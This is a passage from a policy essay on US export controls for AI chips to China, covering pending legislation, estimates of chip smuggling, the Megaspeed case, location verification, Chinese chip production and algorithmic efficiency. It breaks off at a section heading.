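The same statute lets one administration presume denial of export licenses, then sell them, then restrict rentals, so the obvious way to hold it to a policy is to change the statute. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales. The committee passed it 42 to 2 in January.

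As Mast introduced it, the bill would require the administration to notify Congress before licensing advanced AI chips for China and a few other adversaries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* explains that Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that Congress has reviewed arms sales this way since 1976.

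Congress has never stopped an arms sale by joint resolution. The president can veto the resolution, so Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to stop a sale the president wants. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and its neighbors, and Trump vetoed all of them. Congressional review does slow the president down and make each sale public. Making chip licenses public would be a real change, since BIS normally keeps them confidential, but the decision would stay with the president.

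The Senate version goes further, with an 18-month ban on exporting the most advanced chips to countries of concern, according to Senator Jim Banks's account in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Commerce could no longer give blanket approvals for less advanced chips, and before licensing a sale it would have to certify to Congress that the sale would not reduce American supply, take up scarce factory capacity or let unauthorized people use the chips remotely. The ban would bind a president more tightly than a right of review, because the president would need a new law to get out of it.

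Banks presents all this as support for Trump, whose policy already keeps Blackwell chips out of China. But Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued against the House bill in January. It also reports opponents' argument that exporting second-best chips keeps Beijing dependent on American technology. In 2025 the Senate had passed a related measure by Banks that would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips. Nvidia, with the White House's support, successfully lobbied to have it removed from that year's defense bill. The January 2026 rule then adopted part of the same idea, but the next president can cancel that rule.

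The new bill has better prospects. Lawmakers told Reuters that the news about Huang had made Congress more likely to act (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defense bill. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. According to Faisal, the combined version includes the 18-month ban, the 30-day review and a provision on remote access. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. As of December 4, however, the text had not been released and neither house had voted on it.

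If the bill becomes law around the end of the year, the ban will last until the middle of 2028, and Trump will be unable to offer Blackwell chips to China for most of the rest of his term. He will keep almost all of his power to tighten export controls.

### What the licenses have won and what they have cost

Few tools let a president act as fast as export licensing. One letter stopped H20 sales at once, an announcement ended a worldwide licensing system, and the November rule took effect within days. Together, the controls have probably also achieved much of what the Biden administration wanted, because Chinese companies own only about 5 percent of the world's AI compute. Smuggled and rented chips add to what those companies can use.

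Presidents have found it harder to get others to do something in return for a license. The clearest success is in the Persian Gulf. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, began removing Chinese equipment from its data centers in 2023 because its managers concluded that they could not keep both Chinese and American suppliers. Under Trump, the Emirates promised large investments in the United States while negotiating for chips, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department said it would license the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Blackwell chips for G42. The United States had a very strong bargaining position because the Emirates had money, wanted to build quickly and had no other supplier of comparable quality. It is also hard to know how much they would have invested anyway.

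The exchange with China is murkier. In the spring of 2025 Beijing restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which American factories need for cars and weapons. Washington stopped the sale of chip design software to China at the end of May and lifted the ban in early July, after China had agreed to allow magnet exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the H20 licenses were part of the same deal. The president thus got relief from Chinese restrictions in return for loosening his own, and both governments learned that a shortage of magnets could change American chip policy. On the whole, this looks more like a trade between two suppliers who could each hurt the other than like American leverage.

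The seller has borne most of the costs. China brought Nvidia about $17 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and the company now plans on no revenue from data center chips there. Nvidia would have lost some of that revenue anyway, because Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. The damage to American credibility is harder to measure. A Malaysian company deciding what to build would have faced a quota in January 2025, no quota in June 2025, and a license requirement with an exemption for its American competitors in November 2026. This record fits Chatham House's remark that other governments hesitate to rely on Washington. Buyers who can't predict the rules have a motive to find another supplier, even in years when the United States allows the exports.

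The November rule's 90-day period ends on February 17, 2027. By then, overseas data centers with large Chinese customers will have to get a license, rent less to those customers, or risk their future supply of American chips. If most of them give up the customers, the executive will have changed how chips are used in foreign data centers it doesn't own, something no earlier license rule has done on a large scale.

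## How many chips are smuggled, and whether they can be traced

If middlemen will deliver the same chips without an export license, a president who refuses a license only makes the chips more expensive. Smugglers don't publish their sales, but dealers inside China can legally sell restricted chips, so they advertise, and researchers can count the advertisements.

### Estimating the trade from both ends

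The most careful estimate is in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). Its middle figure is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI made two estimates of how many chips have been smuggled to China. One starts from exports and adds up the cases in which prosecutors or journalists allege that chips went missing or went to China, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure because some allegations will be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then increased the result to account for smuggling that nobody has noticed, and this adjustment matters far more. For example, if 150,000 of the alleged chips reached China and investigators have found 80 percent of the trade, the true total is a little under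 190,000. If they have found 10 percent, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's middle guess, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that they have found 25 percent, but it admits that the evidence can't settle the question.

At the Chinese end, it multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each moving about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who import without a dealer. It took this approach from CNAS (2025), which had found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers mentioned their stock, they claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. That implied around 100,000 H100s for sale in December 2024. Dealers have an obvious reason to exaggerate their stock, and CNAS warns that the data are patchy and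 probably unreliable.

Estimating from the export end gives a middle figure of 530,000, and estimating from the Chinese end gives 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both ranges are wide and both calculations use some of the same news stories. Other estimates are lower. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk built on that to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because Epoch thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were the faster Blackwells.

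By Epoch AI's figures, China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025, and the world had about 20 million in all. That gives these shares:

| Estimate | Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share of China's compute | Share of the world's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 19% | 1.5% |
| Middle | 660,000 | 35% | 3% |
| High | 1.6 million | 57% | 8% |

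Even the low estimate is a significant number of chips for China, though the high estimate is still a small share of the world's stock. Epoch AI also estimates that smuggling tripled from 2024 to 2025, about as fast as the stock of chips grew.

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, reports that Chinese customs statistics show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the whole $3.2 billion gap were AI servers at the prices in the largest American prosecution, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone. Some of the gap is probably ordinary servers, and trade records never match exactly.

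The highest estimate is from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.25 kilowatts, so that is roughly 1.2 million H100s, and more in H100-equivalents if many were Blackwells. This estimate may include most of 2026, which Epoch AI's does not, so both could be right. But SemiAnalysis relies partly on private data that it sells to subscribers. Its public evidence is that China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of this gap arises because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first. SemiAnalysis finds the prices suspicious, because servers that went through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is far too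 much for ordinary machines.

Searches for individual shipments find far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments in trade records for 2023 to 2025, worth a total of $13.4 million. That is less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

### Megaspeed

The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. Such rentals were generally legal at the time. According to press reports collected in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025.

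Megaspeed was a surprising customer for that many chips. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes in the Council's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that the company ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and no experience of running data centers. Late that year, the Commerce Department blocked sales of AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a new Singaporean entity took over ownership of Megaspeed from a holding company belonging to Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive who is not related to Jensen Huang. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days after the transfer, in November.

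The allegation that Megaspeed smuggled chips is based on an audit. In late 2025 Nvidia checked Megaspeed's chips at the American government's request, found about 86,000 and could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. American officials suspect that some of the chips went to China. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Jensen Huang said the company "counted every one". Nvidia has not said how many it found in the warehouses.

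The failed count is only weak evidence of a crime, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the 50,000 chips went to China. The Information has reported a larger allegation, that Alice Huang helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 restricted chips into China. If that is true, one network moved about half as many chips as Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in total in 2024 and 2025. But the claim comes from two unnamed people who know her, and some of the chips may be ones Megaspeed bought.

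Jensen Huang had insisted for years that there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling. He gave up that position in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He blamed "our customers' customers' customer" and said that Nvidia had obeyed the law and never knowingly diverted anything. He testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating.

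Huang also said the counting had gone badly because servers often sit in boxes for weeks or months before they are installed, and because Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. According to The Korea Times, he told the senators that Nvidia came to suspect Megaspeed did not want every box inspected. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, reportedly in June 2025. McGuire says Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire calls his answers evasive. Three years after Megaspeed's first purchases, the public still doesn't know whether its chips are in Malaysia or China.

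### Prosecutions and the people who bring them

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a founder of Super Micro Computer, a large American server maker, and two other people connected with the company. Prosecutors allege that the three sent servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company in 2024 and 2025, and that most of the machines went on to China. The indictment does not name Super Micro itself. Epoch AI, citing the indictment, says $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025, while FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, gives $150 million. The buyer was reportedly a Bangkok firm. Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while Thailand's data centers have only a few hundred megawatts in total.

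In Singapore, prosecutors accuse the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI lists the case at about 10,000 H100s and $250 million. The American case against a company called Hao Global is much smaller, but it ended in a plea deal, according to which 1,776 H100s ended up in China. At Aperia's price per chip, those would have cost about $44 million.

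The Export Control Reform Act allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each willful violation. A conviction may deter other smugglers, but it doesn't recover the chips and usually comes long after they are in use. Seizures stop the chips but are rarer. In June 2026, Malaysian customs intercepted 72 servers declared as computer components at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). The servers were worth about $13 million, roughly half a percent of the value involved in the Super Micro case.

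BIS finds diversion mostly through trade data, intelligence, industry tips, self-reporting by companies, and visits to foreign buyers. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters story quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

BIS is small for this job. In fiscal 2024 it had about $191 million for all its work, including licensing, and fewer than 600 employees, only some of them investigators. One export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Even if its budget had doubled since then, it would be less than a sixth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls its resources "extremely constrained". Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress writes in AI Frontiers'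 *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. More agents would help, but they would still need foreign governments to let them in.

### What nuclear inspectors have that chip inspectors lack

IAEA inspectors start with the records of what each nuclear plant has received and shipped. They then measure the stock and calculate what the agency calls material unaccounted for:

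opening stock + receipts − shipments − stock found.

The same calculation applies to Megaspeed's chips. Megaspeed started with none, received 136,000 and reported shipping none away. Nvidia found 86,000, so 50,000 were unaccounted for. Chips are in one respect easier to account for than uranium. They can be counted individually and have serial numbers, so an honest owner's discrepancy should be zero, whereas an enrichment plant handles gas, and small measurement errors almost always leave some discrepancy.

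| Nuclear safeguard | What it does | Counterpart for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Material accounting | Compares records with measured stock | Sellers' own records, but no shared registry |
| Seals and cameras | Show whether anyone moved material between visits | Proposals and small trials |
| Inspections | Let the IAEA check declared sites, sometimes at short notice | Visits by Nvidia or BIS, with the host's consent |
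| Radiation detection and swabs | Identify material and find traces of undeclared work | None, though electricity use gives clues |

The largest gap between nuclear and chip controls is in who does the inspecting. The IAEA sells no uranium, and governments have agreed by treaty to admit its inspectors. When it can't account for material, a government has to answer, and the agency's board can refer the matter to the UN Security Council. Nvidia, by contrast, was auditing a customer that had bought billions of dollars' worth of its products. McGuire sees the case as a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asks whether such companies can hold sensitive technology without "perpetual oversight".

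Engineers are working on an equivalent of nuclear seals for chips. A nuclear seal has a unique pattern that is hard to copy, so an inspector can tell whether somebody has replaced it. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes recognizing a GPU by small physical peculiarities in its hardware. In small tests, the method re-identified up to 100 percent of the chips, which is promising but still a long way from doing so for millions.

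Chip tracking has no equivalent of radiation detection. Inspectors can wipe a cloth over a surface in a plant and later find particles showing that somebody enriched uranium there, but a chip leaves no such trace in a building once it has been removed. A large cluster draws a lot of power, and the Thai case suggests that comparing purchases with the local electricity supply could expose an implausible order, though this wouldn't find a few servers in an office.

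### Timing a signal

The remedy with the most support is the location check that CNAS described, in which a server times a chip's reply. To prove which chip is replying, the chip signs a random number from the server with a secret key stored inside it. Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so the farthest away the chip can be is

300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

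Suppose a chip's owner says it is in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore sends it a message and gets the reply 8 milliseconds later. Light travels about 300 kilometers a millisecond, so the chip is at most 300 × 8 ÷ 2 = 1,200 kilometers from Singapore. It can't be in China, because the nearest province, Hainan, is about 1,900 kilometers away. Light in optical fiber travels only about 200 kilometers a millisecond, so the limit is really about 800 kilometers.

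If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometers away, a range that includes much of southern China. But it might still be in Kuala Lumpur on a slow network. A quick reply can therefore show that a chip is outside China, but a slow one is inconclusive, and the chip has to be tested again. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, a distance a signal in fiber travels and returns in about a third of a millisecond. That is poor for finding a building but good enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China.

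*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a system that needs only new software would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It also argued that signal delay is harder to fake than a GPS reading. CSET researchers have since compared five kinds of check, as one of the researchers explains to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Only signal timing and physical inspection met all their standards for security, accuracy, verifiability and repeatability. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did.

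The industry has been less sure in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's people told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not comment, but a few weeks later, on November 30, it announced that it would require non-US cloud companies that specialize in renting AI chips to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. It gave no starting date. The tool is free and already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). If each GPU is counted as one H100, that is half a percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025.

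A chip in a box has no power and can't respond to a location check, and Megaspeed's chips could have sat in boxes for months. Somebody with physical access to a chip might also extract its key, a weakness that Tee and Happel's fingerprints would address. Even a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a fair objection to using location checks against remote rental, but it matters less against smuggling, because smugglers lie about where the chips are.

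So the checks would mostly produce leads for investigators. If 5,000 chips in one warehouse stop responding to the checks, an investigator knows where to go and which chips to count, which is more than BIS usually knows now.

### Registries, inspections and chips that limit themselves

A registry would show who ought to have each chip. Belfield's version would hold the last recorded owner responsible for a missing one. The technology is simple because makers already number their products, and the running cost would fall mainly on companies that have to report transfers. The main objection is that chips change hands often, from server maker to distributor to reseller, and one false or missing entry breaks the ownership record. Huang told the Senate that the supply chain is too complicated to track. That may be true today, but partly because nobody has to report a resale. If Nvidia's other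 customers had been required to register sales to Megaspeed, Nvidia's no-sale list would have been harder to get around.

Inspections need no new technology. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several kinds of check that could be in place within about a year. Inspectors can open boxes and count unpowered chips, so inspections complement signal timing, but they cost more per diverted chip found. They also require staff, and BIS has few. The owner must also let the inspectors in. One broker's $120 million order was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia's staff, but Epoch AI still counts those chips as smuggled.

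Hardware that limits its own use is the most ambitious remedy and the least ready. A chip can already prove cryptographically which low-level software it is running, and Fleet Intelligence includes this check. A chip could also report how much computing it has done, shut down outside approved countries, or stop working when its license runs out, as in the CNAS design. These features would have to resist tampering by owners with physical access to the chip and plenty of time. Their cost is hard to estimate because it would include both redesigning chips and losing sales to customers who chose another supplier rather than depend on the US government's permission.

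Nvidia objects to all such controls. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025)). The company has a commercial interest in saying this, but the security argument is sound, because anyone who stole the means to switch off American chips could disable hospitals, banks and military systems that run on them.

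### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The bill's central clause, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must show, as far as practicable, whether somebody has diverted the chip.

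Commerce would choose the mechanism. Signal timing, inspections or company statements could all satisfy the law, so an administration that wanted to please exporters could accept paperwork, and a stricter one could require a signal from every chip. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't say they must be unannounced. An owner who knows the date can prepare, which is why nuclear inspectors sometimes arrive at short notice. Commerce could require unannounced audits in its rules.

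The bill would give the executive branch better information about where exported chips are, but no new way to stop them from running. According to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, the legislative text may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip from working outside a set area.

The bill was one of three chip measures that senators were considering in mid-November for the annual defense bill. It had bipartisan support when Huang testified, and may be among the measures that Scott agreed to attach that day. It had not become law as of December 4. If Congress passes it in December and Commerce takes the full year, exporters will have to comply by about the end of 2027.

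### How much leakage is too much

A small group needs perhaps one server with eight chips to run a model it already has. Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled chips is equivalent to more than 80,000 such servers. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about half a year, enough for seven servers. Export controls have failed to keep chips from users who need so few, and location checks won't change that unless they catch nearly every smuggled chip.

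Training a leading model takes far more chips. At Barnett's upper figure of 100,000 GPUs, a developer would need about 15 percent of all the compute that Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered. The Super Micro case alone involved about 141,000 H100-equivalents, if the allegations are right and the chips all arrived. So one large ring could supply a single training run, provided that its chips went to one buyer and into one cluster, but dealers have mostly sold to many buyers. The developer would also have to buy even more chips for the next model while investigators worked through the records of the last purchase. Catching a few big rings does more to prevent such training runs than catching hundreds of small sellers.

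Smuggling would have to be much larger to close the gap in computing power between China and the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If the American share was the same at the end of 2025, the United States had around 14 million H100-equivalents, and smugglers would have had to deliver about twenty times Epoch AI's middle estimate for China to match it. All the smuggled chips provided about as much computing power as SpaceXAI alone was using. If the aim is to keep China's total computing power well below America's, the controls can still work even if smuggling grows to several times its present size.

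Smuggling does more damage to a president who wants to bargain, because it limits what buyers will give up for a license. Epoch AI says resale prices in China can be one and a half to two times the original price. A Chinese company that can buy from a smuggler will give up no more for a license than the license saves it. The government's 25 percent share of H200 sales, which Trump set, is well below the smuggler's markup, but a much higher charge might exceed it. Better enforcement would raise the markup and make a license more valuable, as long as the buyer can't get chips elsewhere.

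## Whether buyers can do without American-controlled chips

For a Chinese buyer, the main alternative is Huawei, the telecommunications company that now leads China in AI chips with its Ascend processors. A buyer might also get by with fewer chips, if better training methods allow it, or keep its old ones running and wait for a better offer. An American license is worth less to a buyer with any of these options.

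### What China makes

Market share figures don't show how many AI chips China makes. Huawei's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to the company's head, Eric Xu, as reported in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, describes Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, as set to dominate the country's market for AI servers. The headline forecast in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* goes further. But Nvidia has nearly stopped selling data center chips in China, so Chinese companies' share would rise even if they made no more chips than before.

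Huawei's AI chips are decent but dated. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, estimates that the Ascend 910C runs language models at 60 to 70 percent of the speed of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. On 4-bit numbers it is about one-seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell chip. Huawei tries to make up for this by connecting more chips together. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that at its September 2026 conference Huawei presented a design for joining a million processors and brought the training version of a coming chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters. Huawei also admitted that supply can't keep up with demand, which is a serious problem because its approach requires more chips.

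Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and Chinese factories at the end of 2025, or 6 percent of the world's AI compute. Adding its middle estimate for smuggled chips would raise the share to about 9 percent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by where the owner is based, so some of these may be outside China, and it counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company. CSIS had forecast 4.6 million chips for China by the same date, but that figure counts individual chips, not H100-equivalents. It included 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, which at 15 percent of an H100's rated speed would equal fewer than 300,000 H100-equivalents.

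China's share of the world's stock of AI chips probably fell in 2026. Epoch AI expected that stock to triple again, so China would have needed another 2.4 million H100-equivalents to stay at 6 percent. If a Huawei 910C counts as two-thirds of an H100, that is 3.6 million 910Cs in one year. According to press reports in 2025, Huawei planned to make about 600,000 in 2026.

### Why it can't make more

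The main obstacle is lithography. ASML has never shipped one of its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, so SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, prints its best chips on older deep ultraviolet machines, which use light of a longer wavelength. SMIC reached what the industry calls the 7-nanometer generation in 2022, four years after TSMC began selling such chips. That was still well beyond what experts had thought possible with the older machines, according to CSIS. SMIC did it by splitting each fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them one after another.

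Every extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the one before it to within a few nanometers, so the factory finishes fewer wafers and spoils more of the chips on them. Engineers call the share of working chips the yield. If a wafer holds 60 large processors, the factory gets 48 good ones at a yield of 80 percent and 24 at 40 percent. At the lower yield, it needs twice as many wafers, and twice as much time on its scarcest machines, to make the same number of working chips.

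Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has restricted from sale to China since December 2024. Huawei says it has developed its own, but if it can't make enough, it could have working processors and be unable to finish them. Some of its earlier Ascend chips were made outside China by TSMC, for a customer that turned out to be connected with Huawei's supply. TSMC stopped those shipments in 2024.

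### The MATCH Act

If machines are what China lacks, controls on machines may be the most effective. The current controls have a large gap, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. They bar American toolmakers from servicing equipment in China's advanced chip factories but still let ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron do so. The MATCH Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in April 2026, would close this gap.

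The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), offered in committee by the bill's sponsor, would give several departments 90 days to list the chipmaking machines that China and a few other adversaries can't produce in volume at comparable quality, and the factories in those countries that make advanced chips. American diplomats would then ask the allies that build such machines to ban sales of them to those countries, deny licenses by default for anything going to the listed factories, and require licenses for repairs. If an ally had not done so after 240 days, with one possible 60-day extension, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself. It could claim authority over any foreign machine with any controlled American content. More recent accounts, including EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits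 on China’s Access* (2026), give the allies 150 days.

The main technical disagreement is over how much the ban on repairs would hurt Chinese chipmakers. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff in the factories full time to calibrate machines and swap parts, and that some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without them. Most of those engineers are Chinese, and the factories could hire them away, but parts would be harder to replace. A DUV machine uses up its lasers, which come from an American subsidiary of ASML or from a Japanese firm, and it isn't clear whether the Chinese maker Beijing RSLaser could supply substitutes. Chinese companies make etching and deposition machines at or near the standard needed for advanced chips, but they have nothing comparable in lithography. If ASML's machines broke down, Chinese production of advanced chips might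 stop for some years.

The Dutch government is fighting the MATCH Act. Its trade minister told parliament in November that the United States should not set export policy for Dutch companies. Dutch legislators have warned Congress that the bill could undermine the advantage it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch also have money at stake, since China provides about 20 percent of ASML's sales this year, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese news report. As of December 4 the bill was still a proposal, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten was about to appeal to Congress directly, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

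The bill would give a president new authority over allied companies but take away the choice of whether to use it. ChinaTalk says that no future administration could undo the core controls alone, and that a president might welcome this because American negotiators could tell China that Congress had left them no power to lift the controls. Both points seem a little overstated to me, because the House text expires after five years and the departments would still decide which machines and factories to list.

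### When the buyer says no

Beijing has been telling Chinese companies not to buy some of the chips that Washington would let them have. In 2025 it first discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20. That September, according to press reports, the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In November the government reportedly banned foreign AI chips from new data centers that receive state money, and told builders to remove any already installed in those less than 30 percent complete.

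Beijing has already told Chinese companies to do without American chips, so a threat to withhold them has little force. The order also gives Huawei customers it might not have won on quality. But Chinese companies evidently still want Nvidia chips, since they pay smugglers well above the list price for them and rent them abroad. And Beijing has so far been refusing second-best chips. No president has offered it Blackwells, so nobody knows whether it would refuse those too.

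### Needing fewer chips

A buyer can also make better use of the chips it has. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, for example by choosing better data or changing how the parts of the model connect. Barnett cites estimates that this algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3 to 60 every year.

Suppose a training run takes 100,000 chips today, and keep the speed of the chips and the length of the run fixed. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the number of years until 1,000 chips are enough is

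log(100) ÷ log(*r*).

| Yearly reduction | Chips after one year | Chips after two years | Time until 1,000 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33,000 | 11,000 | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2 years |
| 60 times | 1,700 | 28 | 1.1 years |

A thousand H100s is not far above the 760 that an overseas data center can provide to Chinese companies under the November rule. The amount of fissile material needed for a bomb can't be reduced to a similar degree. Weapon designers learned to use less, but a chain reaction needs a certain minimum, and no design works with a hundredth of the usual quantity.

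The estimates vary widely, which suggests that nobody knows how to measure this well. A buyer also benefits only from methods it knows about, and the leading companies don't publish all of theirs. So I would treat the two-year figure as possible and the four-year figure as safer to plan around.

Meanwhile, the leaders are using more chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the compute large AI models demand doubles every 6 to 10 months. A company that discovers how to train its model with a third of the compute keeps all its chips running and trains a better model, because its competitors will do the same. If demand keeps doubling at that rate, a leader that uses 100,000 chips now would use between 500,000 and 1.6 million of the same speed in two years. By then, at the 10-times rate, a follower with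 1,000 chips could have matched the leader's old model, but it would be far behind the new one.

Algorithmic progress therefore weakens controls meant to deny someone a capability much more than controls meant to preserve a lead. Barnett is worried about the first kind. His plan would have governments ban training runs above a compute limit and gather all large clusters into monitored data centers. As methods improve, governments would have to lower the limit and monitor ever smaller clusters. He sorts the ways this could fail by how easily governments could recover. If somebody defeats the monitoring on the chips, engineers can fix it. If chips have spread to hidden sites, they are hard to find again. But he thinks algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a method.

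His remedy is to restrict the research itself, perhaps by tracking the fairly small number of people who can advance the field and interviewing them regularly. That would work less well once AI systems could do the research. It would also give up the main attraction of controlling chips, that officials can count them instead of policing what people know.

However, some models now give better answers when they run for longer, so a company that has trained a good model cheaply may still want many chips to get its best answers. Barnett thinks that if dangerous abilities depend on running a model for a very long time, perhaps only large clusters will be able to provide them.

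### Spreading the work around

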